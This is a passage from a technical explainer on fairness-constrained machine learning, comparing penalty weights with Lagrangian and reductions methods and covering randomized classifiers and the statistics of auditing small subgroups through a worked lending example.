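Here cos x represents the loss and sin x the unfairness. As x rises from 0 to π/2, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and the unfairness rises from 0 to 1, so the best x is the one at which the unfairness reaches its limit, ε. If ε is 0.6, the best x is about 0.64, where the loss is 0.8.

The penalty version minimises cos x + c × sin x. Its graph is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end:

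- If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where the sine is 0. This meets the limit with room to spare, but the cosine is 1 instead of 0.8.
- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

Setting c to 0.75, the slope of the trade-off at the correct answer, does not help, because the correct answer is then the highest point of the arch. Its value is 1.25, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2.

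Plotting every achievable pair of sine and cosine gives a quarter of a circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum of the two amounts to sliding a straight line outwards from the origin until it first touches the curve. Changing the weight tilts the line, but it always first touches the curve at an end. A trade-off between accuracy and fairness can bulge in the same way if the model is a neural network.

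The example is weaker if random choices are acceptable. Picking x = π/2 six times in ten and x = 0 otherwise gives an average sine of 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4, which is better than 0.8. But this meets the limit only on average, since x = π/2 breaks it each time it is picked.

A correct weight exists if the loss and the discrimination statistic are both convex, under mild technical conditions. Suppose the loss is (x − 1)² and the limit is x ≤ 0.4, so the best permitted choice is x = 0.4. With a weight of c = 1.2, the penalised objective (x − 1)² + 1.2x has its minimum at the same point. This weight is the problem's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the loss would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. Logistic regression, a standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, meets the convexity condition when the penalty is on the size of the covariance. But the multiplier is usually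 unknown in advance, and the right weight would produce the desired covariance, not necessarily the desired gap in selection rates.

### Finding a weight and answering for it

Ramirez and colleagues also object that developers cannot tell from a weight how fair the resulting model will be. A tolerance of 0.05 directly limits the unfairness allowed, but the effect of a weight of 2 depends on the model and dataset. Developers therefore have to train a model, measure the result, adjust the weight and train again. In one of the paper's examples, which concerns the size of a neural network rather than fairness, getting close to a target of 50% took seven training runs.

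Another test required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 weights tried, which spanned six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The weight that came closest gave an accuracy of 74%, while a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training, hit the target with an accuracy of 84%.

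Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. Each run of this task took about five seconds, so a finer search would have been quick. The objection matters much more when one training run takes days, or when several requirements each need a weight.

Raising the weight c may not reduce the gap. If training always found the true minimum, a larger weight could never increase the statistic in the penalty. But on a dataset of law students, Khatti and colleagues found that unfairness sometimes increased with the weight. They attribute this to the penalised problem becoming harder to solve as the weight grows.

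The last objection is that a penalty makes developers less accountable, because they can easily accept more unfairness without reporting it. Raising a tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 openly accepts more unfairness, while lowering a weight from 2 to 1.5 might have the same effect but look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues describe a classifier that is supposed to have no gap, but whose developers accept a small one for better accuracy and then report only the accuracy. A developer could prevent this by publishing a target and the measured gap alongside the weight, so the weakness is partly one of reporting.

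### When a penalty is the better choice

A penalty adds only one term to the loss, so developers can keep their usual training software. Each step takes little more computation than in ordinary training. A penalty is therefore a reasonable first method to try, and moderate tuning often produces an acceptable result.

Penalties also suit aims that are matters of degree. A hard limit of 0.05 allows a gap of 0.049 and rules out one of 0.051, although the people affected would hardly notice the difference. It also gives no reason to reduce a gap of 0.049, even if doing so would barely lower accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be more natural when a quantity has no clear threshold.

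The weight c is easiest to defend when it has a meaning outside the training program. If a lender measures its loss in dollars per applicant, c is the amount it will give up per applicant to close a gap of 100 percentage points between the groups. A weight of $20 means the lender will pay up to 20 cents per applicant for each percentage point it closes. Managers and regulators can debate that price much more easily than a weight that trades selection rates against squared error.

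### Reporting a sweep over weights

One weight gives little information, so a developer should train models with many weights and report the results as a trade-off curve. The weights should increase by a constant factor, for example 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, with more values where the results change quickly. Each model is a point on a graph, with the gap on one axis and accuracy or cost on the other.

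The gap has to be calculated from actual decisions, not from the surrogate. Plotting the average-score gaps from the lending table against the loss would give a smooth curve that seems to offer many compromises. The selection rates give only two points, one with a gap of 0.12 and 80% of decisions correct, and the other with no gap and 60% correct. A large space between neighbouring points may mean that the sweep needs more weights, or that no weight produces the models in between.

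Results also vary between training runs. Lohaus and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and reported the average and the spread. They also marked the error rate of a model that gives everyone the same decision, so readers can see when a fair model is no more accurate than that. Each group's selection rate and error rates belong beside the curve too, because a gap of zero between groups can mean that everyone is refused.

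The developer can rule out a model that has both a larger gap and lower accuracy than another, but should still show it, because it is evidence of how reliable the method is. The developer should then choose the penalty weight using one set of data and report the final gap on another. Picking the best of 20 models on the same data used for the published result would tend to make the model look fairer than it is.

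## Training with a hard fairness constraint

With a fixed penalty, a developer has to guess which weight will produce an acceptable gap between groups. With a hard fairness constraint, the developer states the acceptable gap, and the training program looks for the weight. The usual method combines the average loss L(f), the discrimination statistic g(f) and the tolerance ε in one expression, the Lagrangian:

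L(f) + λ × (g(f) − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ acts like the penalty weight c, but it changes during training. The program searches for the model whose Lagrangian is smallest when λ is chosen to maximize it. If a model's gap exceeds the tolerance, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ raises the Lagrangian without limit. If the gap is within the tolerance, λ = 0 maximizes the Lagrangian, leaving only the loss. The solution is therefore the model with the lowest loss among those that meet the limit.

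### A weight that adjusts itself

The simplest algorithm alternates between the multiplier and the model:

1. Measure the gap g.
2. Add (g − ε) × the dual step size to λ. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
3. Change the model's numbers by a small step that lowers L + λ × g.
4. Repeat.

Suppose the gap is 0.12, the tolerance is 0.05, the dual step size is 1 and λ starts at 0. The first update raises λ, the penalty weight, to 0.07 for the model's next step. If that step narrows the gap to 0.11, λ rises by another 0.06, to 0.13. λ keeps rising until the gap is within the tolerance. If the gap drops below 0.05, λ falls, which gives accuracy more relative weight in training.

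Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the dual step size is zero. Updating the multiplier λ lengthened training by about 5% in one of their two timing tests and by less than 2% in the other. The developer still has to choose the dual step size, but more values work than for the penalty weight. In the test where none of 20 penalty weights came close to the target, 15 of 20 dual step sizes reached it. The other five were so small that λ did not grow fast enough.

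### Oscillation and damping

The multiplier λ accumulates past violations, so it can still be large when the gap is already small. Suppose the lender whose model uses only the strength of a credit record, strong or weak, wants to cut the gap in average scores from 0.070 to 0.05. It retrains the model fully after each update of λ, and the correct λ is 0.69. After ten updates, λ reaches only 0.18 with a dual step size of 1, but 0.67 with a step size of 10. With a step size of 80, λ jumps to 1.61, which pushes the gap down to 0.023. λ then drops back to 0 and repeats this cycle forever.

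A smaller step size stops the oscillation in this example, but not in every problem. In the cosine and sine problem from the discussion of fixed weights, the correct answer lies at the top of an arch, so the model moves away from it even if λ is exactly right. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a further term,

(ρ/2) × (g(f) − ε)²,

which grows as the gap moves away from the limit. With a limit of 0.6, any ρ above about 2 turns the top of the arch into the bottom of a dip, so a model that starts nearby can settle there. An equivalent remedy, called PI control, makes λ respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. Ramirez and colleagues found the correct answer this way at every limit they tested. The price is one more number to choose.

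### When no single model will do

Now suppose the lender limits the gap in selection rates to 0.05. Its model has only two sensible options. Approving everyone with a strong record produces a gap of 0.12 and is the correct decision for 80% of applicants. Refusing everyone produces no gap and is correct for 60%.

If the loss is the error rate, the model that minimises the Lagrangian approves strong records while λ is below about 1.67 and refuses everyone when λ is above it. With a dual step size of 1, λ rises by 0.07 in each round that the model approves strong records and falls by 0.05 in each round that it refuses everyone. The lender therefore keeps switching between the two models, but the share of rounds in which it approves strong records settles at 5 in 12, because λ then stays level on average (5 × 0.07 = 7 × 0.05).

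The lender can use these proportions as probabilities, picking the first model for each applicant with probability 5/12 and the second with probability 7/12. It then approves 20.8% of group A and 15.8% of group B, which meets the limit exactly. Its decisions are correct 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the best single model that meets the limit.

*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) shows that randomness can improve the best achievable accuracy under a fairness constraint, even if the model knows each person's group. Without a fairness constraint, randomness never improves it. In the paper's example, the only deterministic models that satisfy demographic parity accept everyone or reject everyone, and both are wrong half the time. A randomized model that satisfies demographic parity is wrong three-eighths of the time.

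### The reductions approach

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) presented a general algorithm based on such mixtures. It reduces fair training to a series of ordinary training problems in which some people's data is weighted more heavily than others'. They describe it as a game between a learner, which chooses classifiers to minimize the Lagrangian, and a second player, which sets the multipliers to maximize it. Kearns and colleagues later extended the method to many subgroups, with the auditor as the second player.

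In the lending example, suppose each wrong decision has a loss of 1. The penalty on the gap then adds 2λ to the loss for approving anyone in A and subtracts 2λ from the loss for approving anyone in B. The factor of 2 arises because each group contains half of the applicants. For each person, the decision with the lower loss becomes the learner's target, and the difference between the two losses becomes that person's weight.

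| Applicant | Target and weight at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.07 | At λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | Approve, 1 | Approve, 0.86 | Refuse, 0.2 |
| A, would not repay | Refuse, 1 | Refuse, 1.14 | Refuse, 2.2 |
| B, would repay | Approve, 1 | Approve, 1.14 | Approve, 2.2 |
| B, would not repay | Refuse, 1 | Refuse, 0.86 | Approve, 0.2 |

Up to λ = 0.5, the multiplier only changes how much each mistake matters. Above 0.5, it also reverses some targets, so the learner gets a small reward for refusing people in A who would repay and approving people in B who would not.

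The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every constraint the same multiplier.
2. Calculate each person's target and weight, and train an ordinary classifier on them.
3. Measure how far this classifier violates each constraint. Increase the multipliers of the violated constraints by an exponential rule that keeps their total below a cap, B.
4. Combine all the classifiers so far into a mixture, giving each the same probability.
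5. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. Otherwise return to step 2.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the resulting mixture has nearly the lowest error of any mixture that meets the constraints. Because of the cap B, the mixture can exceed the tolerance by roughly 1/B, even on the training data. Raising the cap from 20 to 100 would reduce this possible excess from about 0.05 to 0.01, but the guaranteed limit on the number of rounds would be 25 times as high.

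The method works with any training program that accepts weighted examples. It needs the protected attribute during training but not afterwards, so a lender could use the finished mixture without asking applicants for their race. It can enforce demographic parity and equalized odds, but not predictive parity or calibration. Precision is a rate among approved applicants, and the classifier determines who is approved, so the weights cannot be worked out in advance.

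The tolerance in Agarwal and colleagues' method limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, not the difference between groups. Two groups can therefore differ by up to twice the tolerance, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) warns in its description of the software. For two groups of equal size, a tolerance of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 0.10.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data about income, re-arrest, bar exams and occupations, using both linear models and decision trees. It could usually remove most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Relative to the original error, the loss was largest on the Dutch census data, which was used to predict who had a prestigious occupation.

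### Being judged by a mixture

The lender's mixture approves about five in twelve applicants with strong records and selects them purely at random. Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge that someone who applies twice could get two different answers. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) collects other objections to randomising decisions for fairness: it wastes information the decision-maker already has, and the burden falls on unlucky people, who are not necessarily those with the most uncertain cases.

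*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) replies that the alternative to randomising is an imperfect single rule. It argues that randomness can discourage people from gaming a system, which helps those least able to game it, and that an organisation can publish all the classifiers and their probabilities. In the lending example, applicants with strong records are also better off with a 5/12 chance of a loan than with the single fair model, which refuses everybody. But they would all get loans without the constraint, so this defence will persuade only someone who already accepts the constraint.

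Mixtures are also less practical for large models because, as *FIFA* (2022) notes, they require storing all the intermediate models. The paper recommends grid search, which Agarwal and colleagues also offer. The developer trains one model for each of many multiplier values and keeps the one with the best trade-off. On new data, grid search's results were very close to those of the mixtures. But the number of multiplier combinations grows quickly. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

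In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead fix the multipliers at their average values and train one final model, accepting that it may be less accurate or slightly exceed the limit. Neither method would help the lender with only strong and weak records, because every multiplier leads to a gap of either 0.12 or 0. A model with more features usually has more options between those two values.

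Another approach keeps the mixture's overall rates but fixes each person's answer in advance, so the same person always gets the same answer. According to *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022), an earlier construction of this kind typically gave similar people very different predictions.

### More than two outcomes

Agarwal and colleagues' method handles only yes-or-no decisions. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends it to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as a full loan, a smaller loan or no loan. Its version of demographic parity requires every group to have the same chance of each outcome. With two groups and three outcomes, this takes 12 inequalities, each with its own multiplier. For each person, the learner calculates a weight for every possible outcome and uses the outcome with the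 highest weight as the target.

They compared the method with ordinary logistic regression on seven datasets with at least three outcomes. For 90.5% of the pairings of dataset and fairness measure, some version of the method was at least as good as logistic regression on both fairness and predictive performance, and better on one. Predictive performance fell slightly on the two datasets with the most outcomes, which concerned crime rates and obesity.

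The extension can also enforce demographic parity and equalized odds together. On three yes-or-no tasks, this combined version improved every fairness measure, though generally by slightly less than a version designed for that measure. Enforcing only demographic parity on an income dataset widened the differences in error rates. The combined version needs a tolerance above zero because the two definitions conflict when base rates differ.

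Zhang and colleagues also handle several outcomes, but train with a smooth loss that suits neural networks. In tests on one dataset with yes-or-no outcomes and three with four or more, their method generally achieved better trade-offs than other methods that act during training.

### True rates for the multiplier, surrogates for the model

Gradient descent cannot use a rate that changes in jumps, so one could replace the rate with a surrogate throughout the Lagrangian. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) points out that training would then satisfy the limit on the surrogate instead of the limit on the rate itself. For the lender, λ would stop at 0.69, where the average scores differ by 0.05 but the selection rates still differ by 0.12.

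Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, use the surrogate only where training needs a gradient. In their proxy-Lagrangian method, the model takes steps that lower the loss plus λ times the surrogate gap, while λ is updated using the actual gap in decisions. That update only requires counting decisions, not a gradient, so the jumps cause no difficulty. The lender's λ would keep rising past 0.69, by 0.07 each round, until some decisions changed. If the surrogate overstated the gap instead, λ would stop rising sooner than if it followed the surrogate, avoiding an unnecessary loss of accuracy.

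The two players now measure unfairness differently, so one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. This makes it hard to find an ordinary equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. Cotter and colleagues proved that a weaker kind of equilibrium still gives a nearly optimal mixture that nearly meets the actual limits. They also proved that a mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints, which greatly reduces the storage problem. The lender has one constraint, so it needs at most two models.

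These proofs assume a procedure that can find nearly the best model in each round. In practice, Cotter and colleagues use gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find such a model when training a neural network. They also describe a version that returns a single model, but it has no guarantees.

### Neural networks on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues tested several newer algorithms on US census data. One task was to predict which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000 a year. About 31% of white people and 21% of non-white people in the data earned that much. The constraint limited the difference between the two groups' average losses, and race was not one of the model's inputs.

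The team compared four constrained algorithms with ordinary training and a fixed penalty:

- The augmented Lagrangian method uses a multiplier and the squared term described above.
- A smoothed version also keeps the model's numbers close to a running average of their earlier values.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss without neglecting the constraint.
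- The switching subgradient method has no multiplier. It lowers the loss when the constraint holds on a sample of people and reduces the violation when it does not.

The table shows averages over ten runs, tested on people who were not in the training data. The gaps, in percentage points, are twice the team's average deviations.

| Training method | Wrong predictions | Gap in selection rates | Average of the gaps in true and false positive rates |
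|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 20 | 31 |
| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 18 | 28 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 12 | 23 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 17 | 22 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 17 | 25 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 21 | 34 |

The smoothed method is perhaps the best compromise, but the improvements are modest. Its selection rates still differed by 17 points between groups, although the actual rates of high income differed by only 10. The plain augmented Lagrangian had a smaller gap in selection rates, but it made the most mistakes and left the largest differences in what a given prediction meant for each group.

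Much of this is probably because the constraint limits the wrong quantity. The switching method kept the loss gap between groups closest to the limit in training, but its selection rates and error rates were no more equal than the ordinary model's. Equal losses do not imply equal rates, whatever the settings, though Kliachkin and colleagues attribute the method's poor fairness to settings that favoured accuracy.

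In a second task, which used data from Virginia and five categories of marital status, a well-tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained algorithms, but the constrained algorithms were less sensitive to their settings. Both tasks therefore suggest that constraints make it more convenient to reach a target but don't produce a much better model.

Kliachkin and colleagues also found no algorithm proven to converge on the general problem, in which a neural network's loss is neither convex nor smooth and the inequality constraints are estimated from random samples. Each existing proof covers only some of these features. For example, the proof for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian requires linear constraints, but the constraints in the general problem are not linear. A developer can still use these algorithms but has to check whether the trained model meets the fairness limit.

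### Building the constraint into the network

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a final layer that replaces the network's scores for a batch of people with the closest set of scores that meets the limit. Training adjusts the rest of the network with this correction in place.

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers from A and B, A's average score is 0.07 higher than B's, and the tolerance is 0.05. The layer makes the smallest change that meets the tolerance, lowering every score in A by 0.01 and raising every score in B by 0.01. It therefore needs each person's group as an input when the network is in use, which rules it out for race and sex in US lending. It also guarantees only that the average scores are close, and a shift this small would not change any decision made by the lender with only strong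 and weak records.

A network with the layer detected smiles in photographs of celebrities with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for the same type of network corrected only after training. The layer also gave higher accuracy with four other types of network and on a second set of photographs. The groups' average scores were almost exactly equal in these experiments, but Troxell and colleagues did not test whether the groups' selection rates were equal.

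### Limits that are impossible or too easy to meet

A model can always meet a limit on the gap in selection rates or error rates between groups, because giving everyone the same decision leaves no gap. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that their problem has a solution. A model can meet limits on loss gaps in a similar way, since giving everyone a score of 0.5 produces a squared loss of 0.25 in every group.

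Training for fairness can produce a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. In Troxell and colleagues' experiments on loans to small businesses, a network with a very strong fairness penalty did this. On the celebrity photographs, networks with fixed penalties met the limit but were right only about 50% of the time. The comparison puts penalties at a disadvantage, because the team chose weights that put the limit far ahead of accuracy. But a hard constraint can also produce a model that treats everyone the same. The lender's best single model with a gap of at most 0.05 refuses everyone, and even its best mixture approves only a third of the people who would repay, down from 80%.

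A second constraint can rule out such solutions. Cotter and colleagues' method lets the user require a minimum selection rate or a minimum true positive rate as well as a small gap. If the lender also had to approve at least half of all repayers, its best mixture would approve about 58% of strong records and 17% of weak ones. Its decisions would be correct 65% of the time instead of 68%.

Combining requirements can make a problem impossible to solve. If the lender demanded a gap of at most 0.05 and correct decisions for 75% of applicants, no model or mixture based on its one feature could meet both requirements. The multipliers would then keep growing, which Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating as a warning sign. In the reductions approach, the cap stops this growth, so the developer has to check the remaining violation instead. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees are meaningless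 if the fairness definitions contradict each other.

### Noise from small batches

Training programs usually estimate the loss and the gap from a small random batch of people at each step. In a batch with 50 applicants from each of the lender's groups, the measured gap in selection rates would typically be about 0.10 above or below the true gap of 0.12, and this random error would also make the multiplier fluctuate.

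Ignoring the direction of the gap makes the problem worse. If the lender approved 44% of both groups, the average size of the gap in such batches would still be about 0.08. With a tolerance of 0.05, λ would keep rising even though the model had no real gap. Using separate multipliers for gaps in favour of A and gaps in favour of B largely avoids this, because chance differences in opposite directions tend to cancel out over many batches. Larger batches also help. So does drawing equal numbers from each group, as Kliachkin and colleagues did, because a random batch of 100 might contain only five people from a small minority.

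Small batches cause a different problem for a fairness layer. If a batch contains one person from each group, a tolerance of 0.05 forces their scores to within 0.05 of each other, however different their circumstances. Troxell and colleagues therefore let small batches exceed the tolerance and use a multiplier that rises after violations and falls when the gap is below the tolerance. They proved that the average gap, weighted by batch size, eventually falls to the tolerance or below. The drawback is that an applicant's score depends partly on who applied earlier.

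## Sampling error and guarantees for people not yet seen

Random error still matters after training ends. A lender checks its finished model on a limited number of people, but it wants to know how the model will treat people who have not applied yet. In the lending example, the gap of 0.12 in selection rates is exact for the 2,000 applicants in the tables but only an estimate for next year's applicants.

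### The margin of error of a gap

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured gap and the true one. If group A has n people and a selection rate of a, and group B has m people and a selection rate of b, the standard error of the gap is

√[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m].

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. If many lenders each drew a new sample and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

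If two groups of 100 people have rates of 0.50 and 0.38, the interval for the gap is 0.12 ± 0.14, or −0.02 to 0.26. The true gap could be zero, or more than twice the measured one. With 1,000 people per group, the interval is 0.12 ± 0.04, which rules out a gap as small as 0.05. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

The size of the smaller group largely determines the margin of error. Suppose the lender compares 1,000 people from group A with 100 from group C, and approves 20% of those from C. The margin is 0.084, and increasing the sample from A to 10,000 would reduce it only to 0.079.

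Error rates have wider margins than selection rates because they are calculated from only some of the applicants. The lender's true positive rates are both 80%, but they come from 500 repayers in A and 300 in B, so the estimated gap is 0 ± 0.06. The lender therefore cannot rule out a true gap of 0.05 in either direction, even though its measured gap in equal opportunity is zero.

### Intervals for very small groups

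The formula is unreliable when a group has only a few members. If a lender has two applicants from a subgroup and refuses both, the subgroup's observed selection rate is 0 and its part of the standard error is also 0, even though two applicants are too few to estimate the rate with any certainty.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case from the Adult income data. The test set contained two girls under 18 whose recorded race was "Other", and the model predicted a high income for neither. The formula gave an interval of −0.204 to −0.192 for the gap between them and everyone else. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws people from the sample, gave the same interval, because redrawing from two identical outcomes always gives the same result.

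Their test chooses between two methods according to the amount of data. It counts the people approved and refused inside the subgroup and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the ordinary interval. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method. This method starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally plausible, then uses the counts to update how plausible each one is. It then simulates many possible gaps and takes the middle 95% as the interval. For the two girls, the Bayesian method gave an interval from −0.19 to 0.49. For 1,522 Black people in the same data, the two methods gave almost the same interval.

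The Bayesian interval for a tiny group depends heavily on the starting assumption. When Ferrara and colleagues started from rates in the training data instead, one version of the interval for the two girls ran from −0.24 to 0.04. Both intervals include zero, so neither shows a disparity.

The test reports a violation when the interval excludes zero. Ferrara and colleagues compared it with the common practice of flagging every gap above 0.10, using 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed cut-off flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the test never did. For one large Adult subgroup, the test detected a gap that the cut-off missed. The test's result also varied between splits for another Adult subgroup.

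With enough people, the test would flag a gap of one percentage point, which could be too small to matter. A lender with a tolerance of 0.05 should therefore compare the whole interval with that tolerance. An interval from 0.08 to 0.16 shows a violation, while one from −0.02 to 0.26 is inconclusive.

### The smallest gap a group can reveal

Ferrara's thesis defines the resolution limit of fairness as the smallest gap that can be detected in a subgroup of a given size. The limit depends on the overall refusal rate. If a lender refuses 30% of all applicants, the size-adaptive test detects that the model disadvantages a subgroup of ten only when at least six of its members are refused. If the lender refuses 50%, the threshold is nine.

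If the lender refuses 90% of applicants, a subgroup with fewer than 35 members cannot fail the test, even if the lender refuses every member. If 34 people each had a 90% chance of refusal, all of them would be refused nearly 3% of the time, which is above the 2.5% cutoff that the test uses in each direction.

When selection rates are near one half and a subgroup of n people is compared with a much larger group, a rule of thumb is that the measured gap in selection rates must be at least about 1/√n to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. The true gap must be about 1.4/√n for an 80% chance of detection. With 100 people in the subgroup, these gaps are 0.10 and 0.14. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 requires about 800 people in the subgroup.

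*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested how often a gap planted in artificial data could be detected. The model's true positive rate was 85% in a large reference group and 70% in the small subgroups, so it wrongly refused 15% of qualified people in the reference group and 30% in the subgroups. The table shows how often a test at the 95% level detected the gap.

| Approximate number of subgroup members with a positive label | Gap detected |
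|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 50 | 58% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

When a group had five qualified people, the test missed the gap more than nine times in ten, so a finding of "no significant disparity" in such a group is almost no evidence of fairness.

### More subgroups, more false alarms

A test at the 95% level wrongly flags a group with no gap about one time in 20. If an auditor runs ten independent tests and no group has a gap, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 35 tests, it is 83%. This is called the multiple comparisons problem. In another experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, ten of the subgroups had no gap, and the test flagged at least one of them in six out of ten runs.

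Two races, two sexes and three age bands make 35 subgroups, counting broad ones such as women and narrow ones such as Black women under 25. Four attributes in the Adult data produced about 228 subgroups with at least two members in the training data. If a model had no gaps, an auditor who tested all 228 at the 5% level would still expect about 11 false alarms. Each subgroup is also smaller than the groups it comes from, so real gaps are harder to detect.

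The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of 5% by the number of tests. With 35 tests, each interval becomes about 1.6 times as wide, and keeping the original width would take more than two and a half times as many people. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

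*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to gaps in true positive rates under ordinary training. On average, 27 of 35 subgroups in the COMPAS data still had significant gaps, as did 61 of about 221 in the Adult test data. Sampling noise therefore does not fully explain many subgroup disparities. In the German credit data, an average of only 0.3 of 31 subgroups had significant gaps, but each test set contained only 500 people, so this is weak evidence that the model was fair.

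The size-adaptive test, as published, does not correct for multiple comparisons, so an auditor who runs it many times is likely to get some false alarms. Because there are many fairness measures, an auditor can also report only the most favourable one. Ferrara and colleagues urge auditors to report every measure they tested.

### Training on noise

A fairness penalty can make a model fit chance differences in the training data. Suppose a small subgroup has only four people who repaid their loans, and by chance a lender's model refuses three of them. The penalty then pushes the model to approve people like those three, which may not help the subgroup's future applicants and may make predictions worse for others.

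*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes SAFER, a training method that penalises only the part of a gap that chance cannot easily explain. This part is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. It is therefore zero for the lender's gap of 0.12 ± 0.14 and 0.08 for a gap of 0.12 ± 0.04.

SAFER uses a smooth approximation of this quantity, replacing the actual decisions with a steep sigmoid. It treats the margin of error as fixed in each training step. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by moving a group's selection rate towards one half, where the margin is wider, instead of closing the gap. SAFER also adds a small penalty to all gaps, because training would otherwise stall as gaps approached the margin of error.

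The study compared SAFER with an ordinary penalty on the artificial data, at similar levels of prediction loss. In subgroups with about six positive-label members each, the ordinary penalty cut the average gap from 18.5 points to 9.5 in the training data, but only from 20.0 to 16.3 in new data. SAFER cut it to 8.7 points in the training data and 12.9 in new data, so more of its improvement carried over.

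The German credit data has almost no detectable gap to fix. As the penalty weight rose to 20, SAFER's prediction loss on this data stayed at about 0.53, the same as without a penalty. The loss of a version that also penalised gaps within the margin of error reached 0.69, which is what a model would get by giving everyone a score of 0.5.

The evidence for SAFER on real data is more mixed. It had the lowest prediction loss on all five datasets among models that at least halved the statistically supported gaps, though its lead on German credit was within the margin of error. But that comparison uses the measure SAFER is designed to reduce. Ignoring the margin of error made no difference on COMPAS and hurt only at high penalty weights on Adult. Much of SAFER's advantage on those two datasets came from the steep sigmoid.

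SAFER also works less well for small groups. If a subgroup has five qualified members, a real 15-point gap will usually fall within the margin of error, so training will do little to help that subgroup.

### When a group is too small to judge

An auditor who finds no significant gap in a small group should report the question as unresolved. The report should include the group's size, the confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected.

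*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing among four responses to a measured gap: fix the model, collect more data, keep monitoring, or do nothing. The choice depends on the size of the gap, the probability that it is large enough to matter, the width of its interval and the number of people in the subgroup. In 38 audits of standard datasets, a rule based only on the size of the gap would have meant fixing the model in 32. Under the full rule, eight of those 32 still called for fixing the model, while 20 called for more data and four for monitoring.

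In simulations, the fuller rule reduced false alarms from 37% to 4% and missed cases of bias from 16% to 5%, but it reduced the average loss from decisions by only 19%. When serious bias was very rare, a version of the rule tuned on other cases waited too long, and the loss from its decisions was 55% higher than the lowest possible. Fan and Wang accept that rare but severe harms may call for precautionary action before the usual evidence is available.

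Waiting for more data may take years, and members of the group bear any harm in the meantime. An auditor can sometimes get an answer sooner by sampling more members of the group, adding data from elsewhere or pooling similar groups. Partial pooling moves a small group's estimate towards the rate in similar groups. Suppose a lender approves four of ten applicants from a subgroup and 50% of applicants from similar groups. If the auditor gives the 50% rate the weight of 30 applicants, the subgroup's estimate becomes (4 + 15) ÷ 40, or 47.5%. This estimate is more stable than 40%, but it could hide a real disadvantage that only this subgroup faces.

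Direct evidence about how a system works does not depend on group size. If a lender that refuses 56% of all applicants turns down all four from a small immigrant community, that would happen by chance about one time in ten. But if the lender's code automatically rejects foreign credit histories, an auditor can identify the problem from a single case. For groups too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends direct evidence such as the features a system uses, the causal path from the protected attribute to the decision, and documented practice.

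### Missing and guessed group membership

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it does not correct errors in recorded group membership. If someone's membership is missing, the auditor has to leave that person out or guess their group.

Leaving people out is safe only if the missing people resemble the rest of their group. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants in B do not state their group, and the lender approves only 20 of them. Among the other 800, it approves 360, or 45%. The measured gap with A is then 0.05 instead of 0.12.

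Random guessing errors usually shrink a gap. If guesses are right 80% of the time in both groups, regardless of the decision, each guessed group is a mixture:

- Guessed A has a selection rate of 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.476.
- Guessed B has a selection rate of 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.404.

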